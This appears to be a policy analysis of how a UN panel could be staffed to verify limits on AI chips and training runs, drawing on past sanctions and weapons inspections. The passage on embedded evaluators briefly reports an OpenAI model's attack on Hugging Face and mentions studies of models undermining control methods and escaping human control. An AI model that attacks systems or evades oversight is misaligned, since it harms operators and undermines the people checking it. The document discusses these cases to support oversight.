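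The Council could also choose limits that a panel can check without access to confidential information, such as the number of chips sold or the electricity a site uses. Those limits would be cruder, because a developer with better methods can get better results from the same chips.

### What evaluators inside AI companies could see and publish

In October and November 2026, two AI companies let outside evaluators work inside their offices, which gives some evidence of how much companies will show outsiders and let them publish. Six METR employees worked at Anthropic with desks, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks.

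Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, and it decides what falls into those categories. They include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

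On 5 November METR published its first results. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what they covered.

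An earlier review had gone much more smoothly. When METR (2026) assessed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in March, the company made five redactions, and METR thought that publishing those passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding. The November assessment covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which its competitors would like to know. A panel that monitored training runs would often ask about equally sensitive matters.

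The access still produced findings that outsiders could not have reached. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report, and METR calculated from that version's figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

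On 16 November, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a more limited pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, all of which study how AI models behave. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for secure on-site work, disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication delays. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners and their planned studies but agreed that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise.

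Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the organization negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. A UN panel would do well to negotiate the same right, because disclosing that a company had withheld evidence would at least help readers judge how far to rely on the panel's finding.

A UN panel would probably get less access than these evaluators did. The companies chose and invited the evaluators and can withdraw the invitation, which is one of Gyges's main complaints. A panel has no power to enter a building, and its report goes to fifteen governments, several of which would want a rival's technical secrets. A company under suspicion also has less reason to cooperate than one that wants to reassure investors.

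Any body that holds such secrets becomes a target itself. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. It believed they had reached no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. The UN gives panel experts laptops only if resources allow, and makes the experts personally responsible for looking after them. If the laptops are as obsolete as the computers the North Korea panel had, a company would have a legitimate reason to refuse to share anything.

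### Few countries make advanced chips

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print their finest patterns. American firms design most of the leading AI chips, South Korean firms supply much of the memory used with them, and Japan is a major source of materials and equipment. China has a large chip industry that is trying to catch up.

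Taiwan is the most obvious source of experts, but it is not a UN member. Its engineers might therefore have no way to apply, and China could block any who did.

If each permanent member insisted on a seat, as on the North Korea panel, and the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea gained the other three on technical grounds, these eight countries would fill every post. The other 185 UN members would have none, and the Secretariat would face the same complaint that Mexico and Costa Rica made in 2009.

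DPPA could look for people who have spent their careers in foreign chip firms or in foreign-owned factories at home, such as engineers from India and Malaysia. They would make the panel more geographically diverse without lowering its technical standard. However, they might still own shares in a former employer or be bound by a confidentiality agreement.

Retired chip engineers are another possibility. They have less to fear from a former employer and may welcome a year in New York. A modern chip factory takes years to build, so a recently retired manager would still know how to estimate what one could produce. The UN would have to check their pensions and shareholdings. It would probably recruit few women this way, since the industry's senior ranks were overwhelmingly male during these engineers' careers.

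Machine-learning expertise is easier to find outside the main powers than semiconductor expertise. Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland, among others, have strong university departments. Their academics could explain how training works and test a public model, but few have managed a training run on 100,000 chips, because hardly anyone outside the largest companies can afford one.

### Knowledge that dates faster than the UN recruits

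Marta Kos, the hypothetical missile engineer, could leave her design office for two years and still recognise a gyroscope good enough for a missile. An expert in methods for training AI models might miss much more in that time. Suppose such an expert leaves an AI company and waits six months to satisfy a conflict-of-interest rule. DPPA and the committee then take another seven months to fill the post, about as long as the gap before the Sudan panel's appointment in 2025. By the end of a 12-month contract, the expert has been out of the industry for 25 months.

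Even evaluators already in place struggle to keep up. METR published its review of Anthropic's 15 July models on 5 November, 113 days later, though it had far better access than a UN panel could expect.

The UN could hire specialists case by case in the fields that change fastest. Guidelines from the UN Office of Human Resources mention "other consultants who may be engaged to support" panel members, so the rules already seem to allow for technical helpers. DPPA would not have to advertise a contract of six months or less, so if a panel obtained training logs in March, DPPA might have a specialist reading them in April.

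Because this specialist would not belong to the panel, the eight permanent experts would have to decide whether to believe an analysis that most of them could not check, and they would answer for it under their own names. Committee members might also suspect DPPA of using short contracts to hire people they would have blocked. DPPA could ask the committee to approve a list of specialists in advance, but any member could then hold up the whole list.

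Some of the eight posts suit this arrangement better than others. Finance, customs, law and data-centre hardware change slowly enough for a normal panel contract, and chip manufacture probably does too. Training methods, model evaluation and cyber security change fastest. The panel would still want one permanent member who could tell good work in those fields from bad, even without knowing the latest techniques.

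### How many people verification would need

Proposals for checking AI companies have mostly concerned evaluators inside individual companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators continuous access, in a passage that Gyges quotes. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic has set a target date of 15 December 2026 for a further proposal on how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

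Two existing arrangements with OpenAI give an idea of the numbers. Apollo Research is placing six people at the company for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that covers only OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour.

| Team | People | Months | Person-months |
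|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| METR at Anthropic, if it stayed a year | 6 | 12 | 72 |
| The draft UN panel, all posts | 8 | 12 | 96 |
| Its training and evaluation experts only | 2 | 12 | 24 |

The panel's two experts on training and evaluation would do as much work in a full year as Apollo Research is devoting to one group of questions at one company. The UN would need 30 evaluators, almost four times the size of the whole draft panel, to cover five companies the way METR covers Anthropic. Gyges thinks METR has too few staff to check even Anthropic.

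The comparison is somewhat unfair to the panel, since METR and Apollo Research work on open scientific questions, while a panel would look for breaches of a specific rule. Counting chips takes fewer people than finding out whether a model is deceptive. The more the Council's limits depended on what models can do, the more the panel's work would resemble METR's.

A larger staff might not overcome limits of that kind. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that it is too early to talk of verifying companies' safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an attack on Hugging Face by an OpenAI model, wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the investigators as well as the companies.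 A UN panel would find this difficult for the same reasons METR did, but it has a greater need to publish its evidence. METR can ask readers to trust its record, but a panel whose chip expert and training expert come from rival powers has to convince people who trust neither of them.

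## Staffing rules that rival powers might accept

The Council would have to settle who could sit on an AI panel before DPPA could look for a chip designer. It could copy the custom of the North Korea panel, but it has other choices. Here are five rules it could use to fill the same eight draft posts:

- **Informal seats:** the permanent members and a few states with large chip industries each get a place.
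- **Free choice by the Secretariat:** DPPA picks the experts and no government can object to a name.
- **Uninvolved states only:** the experts come from countries with no stake in which power leads in AI.
- **Rival pairs:** experts from two rival states examine each case, and both must sign a finding.
- **A like-minded team:** governments that agree on the sanctions set up their own monitoring body outside the UN.

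### Two cases to decide

Suppose electricity records and satellite images suggest that a data centre in a permanent member state spent 30 days on a training run. The run was just under or just over the Council's limit, depending on how efficiently the developer used its chips. The panel must say whether the run was forbidden.

In a separate case, a distributor in a third country bought 5,000 restricted AI chips and promised not to resell them. A year later it can show only 1,200 of them, while a company in a permanent member state is renting out computing time on the same type of chip. The panel must say whether the distributor diverted the missing 3,800.

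Few governments will agree with a finding against them, so a more realistic test of acceptance is whether the accused state treats the panel as entitled to make the finding and disputes the evidence. China passed that test when it answered the North Korea panel's questions about the *Diamond 8*, however unconvincing its answer was.

The table gives the likely results. They are judgements, and the reasons follow.

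| Rule | Would the host accept the data-centre finding? | Would the third country accept the chip finding? | Are the skills sufficient? | Who could stop appointments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal seats | Only if its own expert agreed | Perhaps | Probably | Any committee member |
| Free choice by the Secretariat | Probably not | Probably | Yes, if the UN could pay for them | Nobody, once the Council had accepted the rule |
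| Uninvolved states only | Probably not | Probably | For chips, yes; for large training runs, doubtful | Any committee member |
| Rival pairs | Yes, but both experts would rarely sign | Probably | Yes, if they could share secrets | Either rival, by nominating nobody |
| Like-minded team | No, unless the host was a member | Perhaps, under pressure | Yes | Only the team's own members |

### Seats with and without a veto

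Under the North Korea model, the state with the suspect data centre would probably have a national on the panel. If the panel worked by consensus, that expert could keep a finding against the state out of the report. If a majority could publish, the expert could only add a dissent, and the state would lose much of its reason for wanting the seat. The state would therefore more readily accept consensus, the rule less likely to produce a finding against it.

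The outcome of the chip case would be better, though perhaps only partly. The third country would have no expert on the panel to protect it, but the permanent member whose company received the chips would. That member's expert might agree to name the distributor if the report described the buyer only as "a company in the region".

Governments can also take part without having a veto. About 30 governments, the European Union, the OECD and the UN have each nominated someone to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of research on the risks of advanced AI. The advisers comment on drafts, but the writers and the report's chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, decide what goes in. China nominated an adviser for both full editions, in 2025 and 2026. The United States nominated one only for 2025, and Russia for neither.

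The advisory panel is a limited precedent because it assesses science and does not judge breaches. An adviser can lose an argument about a passage on cyber risk without much trouble, but an expert who fails to stop an accusation against a data centre in their own country may have to explain it to a ministry there.

### Inspectors lent by governments or employed by the UN

The UN has staffed weapons inspections in Iraq in two different ways. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and paid their salaries. This gave it weapons specialists whom the UN could hardly have recruited on its own. They destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons and, in 1996, a biological weapons factory.

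Iraq used the inspectors' nationalities to object to the inspections. In November 1997 it ordered the American inspectors to leave. Two months later it obstructed a team led by an American, Scott Ritter, complaining that the team had too many American and British members. In January 1999 newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's leaders. Iraq had other reasons to obstruct the inspectors, since it had hidden weapons programmes from them, but the reports made its complaint more credible.

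In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees and could take no instructions from governments. UNMOVIC recruited from many countries and ran its own training courses. In January 2003 its head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, reported having about 100 inspectors in Iraq, among 260 staff from 60 countries.

Governments could not reject individual inspectors, but the Council had to approve the head. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, first proposed Rolf Ekéus, the Swede who had led UNSCOM until 1997. France, Russia and China objected, and the Council settled on Blix. If governments could not reject an AI panel's experts, they would probably fight over the coordinator in the same way.

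Employing the inspectors through the UN made it harder to call them American agents, but the United States still did not accept their work. By February 2003 they had found only a few empty chemical munitions, though Blix still had questions about what Iraq had done with its old stocks. He wanted more time, but the United States and Britain invaded in March. An American-led search afterwards found no stockpiles.

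A permanent member accused over its data centre could ignore the Secretariat's experts just as easily. It could also plausibly complain that it never had a chance to object to anyone on the panel. Letting the Secretariat choose freely would work better in the chip case. The distributor's government could not easily say that a rival had picked the experts, and the case would depend on sales records, customs forms and serial numbers, which ordinary panel experts know how to check.

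### How the UN chose its scientific panel on AI

A more recent example of selection by the Secretariat is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, created in August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their terms.

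The Secretariat advertised for candidates for more than five weeks, from 25 September to 31 October 2025, whereas the minimum for a sanctions panel post is seven working days. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for every place. The UN's telecommunications agency, its education and science agency, and its office for digital technologies reviewed the candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 people, 19 of them women, as a single list.

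IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists the proposed experts' nationalities, which the table sorts by UN regional group. Türkiye is in the Western European group for UN elections.

| Regional group | Members | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | Germany (2), United States (2), Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Finland, France, Israel, Italy, Spain, Türkiye, United Kingdom |
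| Asia-Pacific | 10 | China (2), India, Iran, Japan, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | 8 | Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Saint Kitts and Nevis |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | Latvia, Poland, Russia |

The permanent members have seven of the 40 places, with at least one each. Nobody comes from the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines. That matters little for a body that reviews research, but a panel on chip sanctions would need expertise in those machines.

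In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the whole list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said helped manage a large state-owned bank. Ukraine could have blocked that one person on a sanctions committee, but in the Assembly it could only register its concern.

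The United States called the UN's AI science panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It also complained that the selection had not been transparent and said it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The Assembly had created the panel without a vote six months earlier, and two of the 40 members were American, the most any country could have.

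The Assembly's procedure lets the UN appoint a large, varied group of AI experts over a permanent member's objection. Copying it for a sanctions panel would be difficult because the Council would have to give up its committee's power over appointments, and any permanent member could veto that change. The Assembly could create an investigative body itself, as it did in 2016 to collect evidence of crimes in Syria, but it cannot impose binding limits on chips or training runs.

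The scientific panel also has a much less threatening job. It summarises existing research on civilian AI once a year, and the United Nations says the panel will not set or enforce rules. Britain asked the panel's members to agree on how to use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedures. A panel that accused states of breaches would need such procedures even more, since the accused states would look for any irregularity in how it had reached its finding.

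### Experts from uninvolved states

Few states are uninvolved in a technology that almost every government wants. Of the 37 countries with members on the scientific panel, 19 are not permanent members of the Security Council, NATO members, or Asian or Pacific treaty allies of the United States. But those 19 include Iran and Israel, which few people would call neutral, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, where companies trade or use large numbers of advanced chips. If a panel excluded those four, it could still look for experts in 15 countries, including India, Brazil and Austria.

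That is enough for most of the eight posts. It would also open the panel to engineers whom informal seats shut out. The weak point is assessing the training run. If the host says that its developer used only 30% of the chips' top speed, the panel needs someone who knows what large runs usually achieve, and most people with that experience have worked for companies in the United States or China. Without such an expert, the host could accept that the panel was neutral but argue that it lacked the expertise to judge the claim.

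In the chip case, these experts would probably be competent, and the third country would struggle to accuse them of taking sides. The main risk would be that the panel included experts from a trading hub's neighbours and competitors. The Council could reduce that risk by barring experts from cases that involve their own country or a close commercial rival.

States can also disagree about who counts as neutral. The 1953 Korean War armistice created a commission of four "neutral nations" to check that neither side was bringing in new weapons. A country counted as neutral as long as it had not sent combat troops. The American-led side chose Sweden and Switzerland, while China and North Korea chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The two pairs often disagreed, and the American-led command ended the inspections in the South in 1956. If the Council had written the rule for an AI panel, its committee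 could also delay appointments by arguing over whether a candidate's country was really uninvolved.

### Pairs from rival states

If the rival powers' experts worked in pairs, an American and a Chinese expert would examine the data centre together, and the panel could publish only what both signed. Beijing would find it very hard to dismiss a finding against China that a Chinese expert had signed, but many true findings would never be published.

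An invented example shows roughly how large that drawback could be. Suppose there is a 50% chance, before anyone investigates, that a breach occurred. The rival's expert would sign 95% of true accusations and 30% of false ones. The host's expert, under pressure from home, would sign 50% of true accusations and 2% of false ones. If the two experts decide independently, the results are as follows.

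| Who must sign | Breaches that the panel reports | Chance that a published finding is right | Chance of a breach if the panel publishes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's expert only | 95% | 76% | 7% |
| Both experts | 48% | 99% | 35% |

Requiring both signatures makes a published finding almost certain to be right, but the panel then misses more than half of all breaches. The lack of a finding no longer shows that the host complied, because there is still about a one in three chance that it broke the limit. The panel could reduce this problem by publishing disagreements, as the North Korea panel sometimes did in footnotes, although the host would then have less reason to join the arrangement.

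The pair would be highly skilled if both governments sent good people. American export rules might prevent them from discussing how a chip is made, so they would have to base their finding on evidence both could see, such as electricity use. Either government could also stop the work by refusing to nominate anyone.

Pairing experts from rival powers would be easier in the chip case. The same missing chips could not have gone to both powers, so one expert would often have no government to protect, and both might be willing to blame a distributor in a third country. The third country's government might fairly object that two great powers had decided its guilt between themselves.

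Argentina and Brazil have made a related arrangement work since the early 1990s. Through a joint agency, inspectors from each country check the other's nuclear plants. Each government accepts this because it gets the same access in return. Both had already decided to give up nuclear weapons and wanted to prove it, whereas the United States and China have not agreed to any limits on AI training.

### A team of like-minded states

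A group of governments can staff a panel outside the UN without its opponents' approval. On 16 October 2024, less than six months after the North Korea panel ended, Japan, South Korea and the United States announced the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue its work, according to Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 DPRK Sanctions Committee (2006)*. The other eight members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

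The team includes five of the seven states that had always had seats on the UN panel, but not China or Russia. No Council member can delay its appointments or end it with a veto. However, North Korea's foreign minister called the team unlawful and illegitimate within days of its announcement.

Penton-Voak had argued on 38 North for moving the work outside the UN, but listed several drawbacks. Nobody would be obliged to help the new body. It would also lack the UN status that had largely protected the panel from lawsuits by the companies it named, so it would need expensive lawyers. He suggested housing the new body within an existing international organisation. An AI team would also risk lawsuits, since it would be accusing some of the richest companies in the world.

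An outside team can put evidence before the Council but cannot make it act. In May 2025 the head of the Open Source Centre, a British research group, showed Council members pictures of ships the group had tracked carrying North Korean coal and iron ore. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *9912th meeting* (2025), the United States planned to propose those ships for the sanctions list. The sanctions committee, on which Russia and China still sat, had not added a vessel to the list since 2018. Denmark said it would rely on independent sources, including the new team, but strongly preferred to have the UN panel back.

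Of the five arrangements, this one has the most expertise in chips, because the 11 states include all the leaders of the chip industry except Taiwan and China. A third country that buys its chips from these states might cooperate with the team for fear of losing its supply. The team would then be able to count the missing chips, though the country's government might never accept the team's right to ask about them.

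The data-centre case is much harder. If the site were in China, Beijing would reject the finding as the work of its rivals. If it were in the United States, the team would have to accuse its most powerful member to report a violation, and few governments outside the group would believe a finding that cleared it.

Governments may still use this model again. After Russia and China vetoed the Iran panel in September 2026, France said it would study how to enforce the sanctions. The Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reported that one possibility was a similar team including France, Germany, Britain and the United States.

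### What the United States and China have agreed

The two leading AI powers have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not agreed on a limit that a panel could monitor.

On 20 September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The talks excluded chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Six days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

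In November Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel depends on each government to report its own side's incidents, so it does not need an investigator both trust.

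Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Trump warned that regulating AI could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In an interview afterwards, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced AI chip China could buy under licence, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026).

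These positions matter for both imagined cases. Without an agreed limit on training, the data centre has broken no international rule. The limit on chip sales is American, so a UN panel that looked for diverted chips today would be enforcing one permanent member's trade policy against another. China would have good reason to refuse such a panel, whoever sat on it.

The exchange on testing could still make a later panel easier to staff. Much of the data-centre dispute is about how to estimate the size of a training run. If American and Chinese specialists agreed on a method before anyone was accused, the panel's experts would have less room to disagree along national lines, and their nationality would matter less.

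### If a power rejects the mandate

Sceptics can argue that none of these rules matters much, because governments accept or reject a panel based on its purpose. The best evidence is the Iran panel, which Russia and China would have rejected whoever its members were. The United States voted against the scientific panel on AI even though the panel had as many US members as the rules allowed, and its main objection was that the UN should not be dealing with AI.

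Better staffing also does not seem to have been enough to get UN weapons inspectors into Iraq. The Security Council changed how it staffed the inspections in 1999, but Iraq kept the inspectors out until November 2002, when it faced the threat of an American invasion.

A power that rejects the panel's mandate will accept only a membership rule that lets it block unwelcome findings, and it has no reason to cooperate under any other rule. For a data centre on its own territory, where it controls entry, the electricity records and the staff, there may be no workable compromise.

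One reply is that a panel's findings have audiences besides the accused state. Banks and insurers acted on the North Korea panel's findings while the Council did nothing. Chip makers, cloud companies and customs services could do the same with a finding about the missing 3,800 chips, and they would want to know whether the panel's members were competent and honest. The third country may have no objection to the mandate and only want to be sure that a rival has not rigged the panel. A good membership rule can give it that assurance.

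Governments also change their minds, sometimes quickly. UNMOVIC spent almost three years recruiting and training inspectors while it had no access to Iraq. When Iraq agreed to admit them, they began inspections less than three weeks after the Council's new resolution. If the Council had waited for Iraq's consent before choosing a staffing rule, it would have had no inspectors ready to send.

A bad staffing rule can also turn a government against a panel whose mandate it accepts. Reports of American eavesdropping damaged UNSCOM's standing with Council members who had voted for inspections, and in 2021 Russia complained about who sat on panels it was otherwise willing to renew. In such cases, changing the membership can keep a panel working.

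The reply is convincing for the diverted chips but much weaker for the data centre. Banks and suppliers can pressure a distributor in a trading hub, but a permanent member that makes its own chips, or already has enough, can keep inspectors out and veto the renewal of the panel's mandate.
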